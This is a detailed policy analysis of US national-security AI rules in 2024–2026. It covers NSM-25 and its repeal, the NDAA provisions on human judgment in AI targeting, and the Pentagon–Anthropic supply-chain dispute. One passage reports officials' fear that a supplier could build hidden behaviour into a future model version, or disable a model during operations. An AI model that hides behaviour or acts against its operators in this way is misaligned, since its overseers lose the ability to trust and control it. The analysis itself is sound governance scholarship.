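The second tier covered "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights or safety, among other things. The framework listed uses presumed to meet this test, including identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their safety or liberty. A program that ranks lorries as targets was not on the list but would probably have met the general definition. The framework left AI inside weapons to Directive 3000.09.

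An intelligence agency that wanted, for example, software to identify suspected fighters from phone records first had to document the software's purpose, expected benefit, possible failures and data quality, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. The agency then had to test the software in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups, train operators to recognise the software's failures, counter automation bias and establish who was accountable for decisions. It had to keep monitoring the software once it was in use.

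These requirements went well beyond a signature on each name. They would have given inspectors a file that included the test results and the reasons for accepting the risk. But they set no maximum error rate and did not specify how long an analyst should spend on each name, so an agency could have followed every step and still deployed a program that was wrong more often than outsiders would have thought tolerable.

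A chief AI officer could waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system, but could not waive the nine prohibitions. To grant a waiver, the officer had to determine in writing that following the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable. The officer had to report it to the agency's leaders immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Directive 3000.09 sets no time limit on its waivers.

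### Who checked, and what the public could see

All the routine checking took place inside the executive branch. Each agency had to have a chief AI officer, a governance board and officials responsible for overseeing privacy, civil liberties and safety, who reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy. The chief AI officer had the awkward job of overseeing compliance while also promoting AI's benefits, removing barriers to its use and deciding on waivers, and would normally chair the board.

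The agencies also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each. From this the White House would have learned that a casualty-estimation program existed and how the agency managed its risks, but not how staff treated any particular estimate. Congress had a partial view through the civil liberties officers, who had to describe every waiver in the periodic reports to legislators that a 2007 law already required.

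The framework did not require agencies to publish their inventories. The public was entitled only to lists of any categories that departments had added, the oversight officials' yearly reports as far as secrecy allowed, and the number of waivers granted and still active. People might have learned, for example, that the Pentagon had issued forty waivers, but not which systems or safeguards they concerned.

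It is unclear whether any agency published a waiver count or an oversight report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's commentary *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the framework's requirements but cites no record of how agencies had followed them. This is only weak evidence that agencies published little. The timing was bad for compliance. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying the safeguards. By then Trump had been in office for three months and had ordered officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

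The framework set no penalty for agencies that broke its rules. It required procedures for investigating misuse and holding staff accountable, and it required agencies to update their whistleblower protections. People outside the government could not sue to enforce it, because a footnote stated that it created no right enforceable in court against the United States.

### What replaced it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase is broad enough to include the framework, though the memorandum does not name it, and any guidance that departments wrote under it. The repeal took effect immediately, but officials had 90 days to write new governance rules.

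The policy in NSPM-11 has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available. "Adaptation" favours commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers. "Assurance" requires systems to be tested and to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also aims to stop suppliers from disabling software that the armed forces depend on. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads remain responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law, and agencies may not use AI to censor, to build in ideological bias or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

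Like the 2024 entries that contained the word "unlawfully", the accountability section's ban on unlawful surveillance adds no limits beyond those in other law. It also has weaker enforcement than those entries had. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the section's commitments some of the clearest on civil liberties in American AI policy, but notes that the memorandum sets up no oversight body or reporting duty to enforce them. By contrast, an agency head who keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

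The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention asylum, casualty estimates or nuclear weapons. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. It also drops the framework's high-impact tier, minimum safeguards, inventories and waiver counts, along with the instruction that military uses of AI follow the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a voluntary statement the United States announced in 2023. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which may cover some of these subjects.

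EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. A memorandum cannot remove their constitutional rights, but this one gives officials very little guidance on screening asylum seekers, who are not citizens.

NSPM-11 ends with a clause stating that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. NSM-25 had the same clause, so an asylum seeker refused by software could not have sued under Biden's rules either. The repeal mattered more inside the government, where an employee who objected to such a system could no longer cite a written prohibition.

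### The missing policy and the surviving rules

NSPM-11 ordered the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget to issue a governance policy for national security systems by 3 September 2026, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy is supposed to match the government's civilian AI rules as closely as appropriate. Those rules, set out in a 2025 memorandum known as M-25-21, require testing and human oversight for their own category of high-impact uses, so copying them closely would restore a good part of what the repeal removed.

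No such policy was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The two bodies may have issued one without publishing it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how the committee is run, but its stated purpose is cybersecurity, so it is not the missing policy.

Some of the old limits also rest on other rules. The entries against unlawful discrimination and suppression of speech repeated existing law, which still applies. Directive 3000.09 still governs AI in weapons. Congress declared in the 2025 NDAA that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. A president cannot rescind that provision by memorandum, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it focuses less on the warnings and advice that inform the decision.

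The prohibitions on untested casualty estimates and automated immigration decisions have weaker substitutes. Humanitarian law still requires anyone planning a strike to take feasible precautions, and NSPM-11 includes a general testing requirement, but neither specifically requires a trained person to oversee an AI casualty estimate. M-25-21 applies to civilian immigration software but not to the national security systems that the 2024 prohibition covered.

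### Was the repeal justified?

To justify the repeal, NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* also says NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates".

The complaint about delay is plausible, because assessments, realistic tests and outside reviews take time, and an agency with a useful tool might have waited months for paperwork that served no purpose. But neither document gives an example of a system that the framework delayed, and waivers were available when a safeguard obstructed critical operations. Speed is also a poor argument against the nuclear prohibition, which was meant to keep a person in the process even though a machine could complete it faster.

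The argument about suppliers is weaker still. NSM-25 told officials to simplify purchasing so that less experienced companies could compete, and none of the nine prohibitions favoured one company over another. The fact sheet itself reports that in May 2026, a month before the repeal, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks. NSM-25 evidently did not prevent the Pentagon from using several suppliers.

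EPIC replies that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. This fairly describes the public text, though EPIC does not discuss the order to write a replacement policy.

Others saw less of a break. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, approved of the emphasis on testing and control. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told the same outlet that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Biden's memorandum had also promoted adoption. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the framework was meant to give agencies access to the most powerful AI as well as to prevent misuse. Klare goes further and treats NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution.

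Much of this disagreement comes from what each writer compares NSPM-11 with. Klare compares it with Trump's 2025 orders, which called for fewer restrictions on AI, and by that measure a duty to test is a step towards caution. Horowitz and Shanahan focus on broad principles that were kept, such as the responsibility of commanders, while EPIC focuses on the specific prohibitions and procedures that were dropped. EPIC's comparison is the most useful for checking whether an agency has kept a promise, because an inspector can verify that a risk assessment exists much more easily than that a commander feels accountable.

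*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate assessments by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer. On enforcement, Horowitz argues that accountability through the chain of command works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Nguyen is more positive about the memorandum. He calls its approach "assured intelligence", in which agencies adopt AI quickly but build their own means of testing it. But he does not want the executive branch to set the limits alone, and he wants Congress to write the accountability rules, the surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules into law.

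## Congress's attempt to put human judgment into law

Directive 3000.09 and Biden's list of forbidden uses were both vulnerable because the executive branch, which wrote them, could also undo them. In May and June 2026, a group of senators introduced bills that would put similar limits into statute. Parts of the bills went into the Senate committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, and the House wrote its own, shorter provisions. Neither set of provisions was law on 8 December 2026, when the compromise between the two chambers came out.

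Legislators try to put human judgment into law through the NDAA because it passes every year and presidents rarely veto it. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many were meant to speed up adoption, though one created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares in detail the five 2026 Senate bills that deal directly with the use of force. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill centres on testing and certification. Adam Schiff's makes a named commander answerable for each attack or class of attacks. Elissa Slotkin's consists almost entirely of prohibitions. Kirsten Gillibrand's sets up approvals and reports for risky uses of AI, and Mark Kelly's is about designing weapons that people can understand and control. All six sponsors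 are Democrats, and Republicans held the Senate majority.

### What the bills would forbid

Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor or profile people in the United States, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Just Security finds broad agreement on these limits across the bills. The senators differ more over exceptions and over which software the rules should cover.

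Senator Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, sets the strictest limits on weapons. It would stop the Pentagon from even developing autonomous weapons, with exceptions mainly for supervised defence against incoming attacks and for non-lethal force against equipment. The Army would have to give up its drone that hunts rocket launchers in a valley where signals are jammed. The bill would also forbid AI from selecting nuclear targets, which the other nuclear bans do not cover.

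Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would permit autonomous weapons after a senior review much like the directive's. But it would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link from attacking targets that no operator had selected. This would probably rule out the Army's drone too, although the Army might argue that its operator had selected a type of target in advance.

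Schiff's bill also restores several of Biden's prohibitions and extends them to uses with a forbidden "outcome", whatever the agency intended. But a later section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the prohibitions. Read literally, that would allow an unarmed AI agent to track protesters, which is very unlikely to be what Schiff intended.

The Coons-Reed bill is more permissive. It would exempt some categories of weapon from legal and review requirements, including continuously supervised weapons that the secretary of defense considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. Congress would have to receive notice of the intended use and not object.

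Only some of these provisions would affect the program that ranked the vegetable lorry first. Gillibrand's bill covers "target recommendation for lethal operations", so an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve the program in writing before anyone used it in a real operation. Schiff's bill applies its main requirements only to weapon systems and exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify possible targets. Slotkin's ban on lethal force concerns autonomous weapons, and the lorry program was not one.

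### What testing must show

Every bill relies on testing, but most don't define what counts as passing. The Coons-Reed and Gillibrand bills require rigorous or realistic tests without setting a benchmark. Schiff's is more specific about test conditions and would require realistic civilian presence and behaviour, as well as quarterly cyber tests. Testers "may" also check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the machine's suggestions. This optional test would have been the most useful one for the lorry program.

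Slotkin's bill is the only one with a numerical comparison. It would let the secretary of defense waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained people doing a similar job. This seems fair, because refusing to use a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a tired crew could lead to more deaths. But whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how the Pentagon counts errors.

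Suppose the Army wants a waiver for its drone. It tests trained operators and the drone's software on the same 100 launchers and 100 lorries. The operators are cautious and miss many launchers, but they almost never mistake a lorry for one. The software finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. The Army then sends the drone to a valley with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, where the software makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as in the test. The table shows the expected results, using invented figures.

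| | Launchers missed | Lorries mistaken for launchers | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, in the test | 16 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 8.5% |
| Drone, in the test | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 4.5% |
| Operators, in the valley | 1.6 of 10 | 10 of 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Drone, in the valley | 0.5 of 10 | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% |

The drone passes the test easily, with about half the operators' error rate. In the valley it makes about three and a half times as many mistakes as they would, and nearly all of them are attacks on civilian lorries. The only change is the mix of vehicles it meets. A useful version of Slotkin's rule would count the two kinds of mistake separately, because missing a launcher and killing a driver are different failures. It would also need to account for scale. A drone fleet that matches human accuracy but checks ten times as many vehicles will hit ten times as many lorries.

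Early tests of Maven show that a real system could fail such a comparison. According to Just Security, the software identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30 per cent. But Slotkin's rule would not have applied, because Maven recommends targets to people.

### Records, and who hears about failures

Schiff's bill would require the most useful records. Each covered weapon would have to keep data on target selection, the logic of the decision and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review of compliance. An inspector could then see what the software had relied on and, if the log was good, what the operator had done before approving. Gillibrand's bill would more vaguely require logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review", and Kelly's would require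 the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. For the lorry program, coverage matters more than wording, because a list produced at headquarters would fall under Gillibrand's rule but not Schiff's.

Schiff's bill would set up a central repository for failures under the director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester. The secretary would also have to report twice a year to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers on significant operational uses of AI, including incidents that killed or injured civilians.

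Gillibrand's bill sets shorter deadlines but covers different events. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because the duty applies to categories, a second targeting program might need no notice. Companies that supply the most advanced models would have to report stolen model weights or tampered training data within 72 hours, and dangerous new model behaviour within seven days. The secretary would then have a week to tell Congress. If a program mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher, the error would not clearly be reportable unless the secretary decided that it was.

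Families of people killed by mistake would be told nothing under either arrangement. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the Pentagon deploys an AI system.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June. The AI rules largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and borrow substantially from Kelly's, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Reed was the committee's senior Democrat, and the Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

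The main rules, in section 1647, keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add a requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The second phrase comes from Kelly, who added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The section defines this responsibility as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the system's use of force, ensure that the system complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates.

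Section 1647 could change the rules more than it first appears to, because it comes close to forbidding weapons that nobody can interrupt after launch, which Directive 3000.09 allows. Nobody can intervene in the Army's drone once the enemy jams its radio. The Pentagon would probably answer that the commander controls the drone by setting a two-hour limit and a fixed area before launch. If a court or a committee accepted that argument, "ultimate human responsibility" would add little to the old standard. If it did not, the Army could not use the drone where it is most useful.

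The draft applies to AI used in targeting as well as to weapons, so it would cover the lorry program. Covered systems would need a way to stop them, a fail-safe that returns control to a person, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to sort these systems into two tiers by the human judgment they require and train staff to question and override them. The chief weapons tester would check that systems work against an adversary who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Including near misses is useful because they can expose a recurring fault before it kills anyone.

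The records rule would have helped the inspector in the lorry case more than anything in the directive, because it would have revealed the phone data and the reasoning that put the lorry first. But as Liang summarises it, the rule does not expressly require a record of what the officer did. Schiff's wording covers this, and such a record would show whether the officer had opened the file.

The draft forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. This is firmer than the 2025 statement of policy but narrower than Biden's rule, because AI could still replace the people who assess a warning for the president. The draft also adopts Slotkin's other two prohibitions but omits her waiver. Its limits on domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democrats' bills.

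### The House leaves more to the Pentagon

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June. Section 1524, sponsored by Democratic Representative Sara Jacobs, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and lists subjects the new text must address, rather than setting detailed requirements.

| | Senate committee's text | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Sets rules in statute | Orders a new directive |
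| Software covered | AI used in targeting | AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on force |
| Human role | Defined by the ability to supervise, intervene or stop | Human responsibility and intervention, for the Pentagon to define |
| Records | Target-selection data and logic | "Auditability" and "traceability", details left open |
| Failures | Repository that includes near misses | Reporting programme for incidents and vulnerabilities |

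The House wording on software may be the broader of the two. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, reported that the wording would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change". A program that compared three plans of attack would then need some safeguard even if it never proposed a target.

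But the House bill would let the Pentagon choose the safeguard. The Pentagon could satisfy a duty to address "human intervention" with a paragraph that repeats the current standard. Trump had also ordered a rewrite of the same directive on the day the House committee approved the bill, so officials might say that their own revision already covered the subjects the bill lists. There is a reasonable case for the House approach, since technical rules in statute can become outdated before Congress amends them. But that argument is stronger for letting the Pentagon choose test methods than for letting it choose which records to keep.

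### The compromise bill

The House version first stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On 30 June members voted 224 to 198 to reject the rule for debating it, which would also have attached a voter-eligibility bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft.

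The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and also contains bills on intelligence, the State Department, water projects and forests. It did not yet have a bill number then, so both chambers still had to pass it before it could go to the president. A veto looked unlikely because the bill met Trump's request for defence spending, apart from an extra $350 billion in mandatory money (Carter, 2026, *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*).

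The bill's opening titles treat autonomy mainly as a capability to acquire, with requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships and a plan for reconnaissance formations built around drones. The rules on human judgment appear much later in both chambers' drafts, and it is not established which of them the negotiators kept, or in what words. Sections 1647 and 1524 therefore show what each chamber was prepared to propose, but they cannot be cited as requirements on the Pentagon.

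### What Congress could enforce

The clearest advantage of a statute is that a president cannot cancel it by memorandum. Congress could still repeal it later, and could do so in any year's NDAA. A president could also sign the act while declaring that a provision intrudes on his powers as commander-in-chief, as several presidents have done with defence bills.

A statute also gives committees a right to information, but officials do not always deliver it. The committee's own draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would withhold 15 per cent of the travel money of the Air Force secretary's office until the secretary submits a missile strategy that the previous year's act required. Another section is stronger and would bar the Pentagon from spending anything to lower the alert level of its intercontinental missiles, with narrow exceptions. A similar ban on paying for any targeting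 system that keeps no decision records would be easy to check and hard to ignore.

Schiff's bill has the toughest consequence for a breach. Within about a year of enactment, the secretary would have to review the systems already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that he could not certify. Under the same paragraph, he would also have to give any justification for "continued use" while engineers fix the problem. The two instructions conflict. The secretary would be certifying his own department's systems, and under pressure in wartime he would probably rely on the provision for continued use.

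Courts are unlikely to settle such disputes. American judges generally treat decisions to attack foreign targets as matters for the president and Congress. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of a suit by the family of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike. A suit by the lorry driver's family would probably be dismissed too, even if the Army had broken section 1647. A supplier might sue over a contract, and a soldier might challenge a punishment, but in neither case would a court normally decide whether a strike involved enough human judgment.

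Congressional committees can read classified reports but usually cannot discuss them in public. A senator who learned that a targeting program had a high error rate could question officials behind closed doors, press for a funding cut or draft a new provision, but usually could not tell voters why. The bills also apply mainly to the Department of Defense, so the CIA could run the lorry program without following most of them. Schiff's bill would extend its surveillance limits, but not its weapons rules, to other agencies that receive the department's AI systems or data.

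Even a diligent committee would have trouble deciding whether the Pentagon had complied, because the bills do not specify how much time, information or independence an operator needs, and they do not address the pace of a campaign. The officer who approved sixty targets in half an hour could have stopped any of the strikes, had been trained to question the software, and understood the operation he was part of. He would have a good argument that he had exercised ultimate human responsibility over all sixty.

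## Limits written into supplier contracts: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Two of the limits that senators tried to put into law in 2026 had already existed in a supplier's terms of sale. Anthropic, an American company, had supplied its AI model Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for these agencies, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

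Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Security officials did not object to the terms at the time. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both prohibitions in place.

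### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth then extended the demand to all suppliers in a January 2026 memo on AI adoption, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a further instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

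Under this wording, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026). It does not have to comply with policy. If a commander used a model in a way that broke Directive 3000.09 but no law, the use would arguably still be lawful and the supplier would have no grounds for complaint.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Fortune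 (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying they were "very close".

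### The Pentagon's case

Officials presented the dispute as one over control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the two prohibited uses. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

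The democratic argument against letting suppliers set these limits is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that may rule out one lawful use today could rule out another next year. But refusing to sell a product for a particular purpose does not amount to the "veto power" over military operations that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. The Pentagon could have bought another product for those uses, and Hegseth himself had told Amodei that he had many suppliers to choose from.

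The other argument was that the military might not be able to rely on Claude in war. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If his account is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless to a commander with missiles already in the air. Anthropic replied that its limits concerned broad areas of use and that it did not want to take part in operational decisions.

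The fear that Anthropic could switch off its model remotely was unfounded, because it gives the Pentagon or its contractor a fixed copy that it cannot alter or shut down afterwards. In the California case the government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic could hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. That argument is harder to dismiss, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. However, the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque AI models, although officials no longer trusted Anthropic as they did other suppliers.

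Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This concern about reliability does not depend on a risk of sabotage. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

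### Anthropic's case

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because of their unreliability, not on principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might become critical too. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

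This kind of argument weakens as the models improve, and in his statement Amodei gave no error rate that would change his mind. The prohibition was also narrow. Anthropic's terms would have allowed an officer to use Claude to rank the sixty targets that included the vegetable lorry, because the officer approved each one. US forces used Claude in targeting during the war with Iran.

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If buying and combining the data is lawful, a contract for "any lawful use" permits it. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal did not answer Anthropic's concern, because the Pentagon and Anthropic probably meant different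 things by the term.

Congress had not closed this gap, and a company does not need a statute to decline work. But a company's terms of sale restrict only its own product, which is an argument for Congress to act. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors and offered to help it move to one.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws.

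| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the defence procurement law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply-chain law, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
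| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She held that the defence procurement law, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, covers covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Hegseth was also supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees discussed none. Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures against Anthropic but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

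The Washington judges gave the government much more latitude. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the contract authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

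The judges applied different laws and also wanted different evidence. Lin looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao suggested that an unpredictable technology and a distrusted supplier might be enough. Every advanced AI model is somewhat unpredictable, so this standard would leave any supplier open to the supply-risk label once officials stopped trusting it. The industry association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

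For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had announced no decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

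The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. They do not test whether Anthropic could have enforced the two prohibitions, because the company never accused the Pentagon of breaking them.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, although the agreement's published terms are less absolute.

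| Published term | Does it add a limit? |
|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes" | No, this is a permission |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Very little, since the Pentagon writes the policy |
| Testing of AI in weapons under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 | Slightly, by naming the version |
| Private information handled according to the Constitution and surveillance laws | No |
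| No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Yes |
| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Yes |
| Model runs only on cloud servers, behind OpenAI's own safety filters | Yes, by technical means |

The weapons clause would prevent very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each autonomous weapon. OpenAI says the contract will still apply today's laws and policies even if the government changes them. The wording supports this for testing, where it cites the directive by date. But the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", which the Pentagon is under orders to rewrite.

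The surveillance terms are stronger. OpenAI and the Pentagon added the most important ones on 2 March, after the original announcement, and they cover the purchased data that worried Amodei. But they prohibit only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who collected Americans' records while looking for foreigners might not break them. They also protect only "U.S. persons and nationals", which leaves out most asylum seekers.

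OpenAI relies most heavily on limiting deployment to the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the agreement rules out. That is correct for the Army's drone in the jammed valley, which could not reach a server. But a weapon with a working data link could take instructions from a server, and the filters would then have to catch that use. Limiting deployment to the cloud would not prevent a program from ranking lorries for an officer at headquarters.

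OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It is unclear whether the other suppliers in the May agreements for classified networks obtained the same limits, or any at all. Hegseth's memo required "any lawful use" language in all their contracts.

### Who would notice a breach

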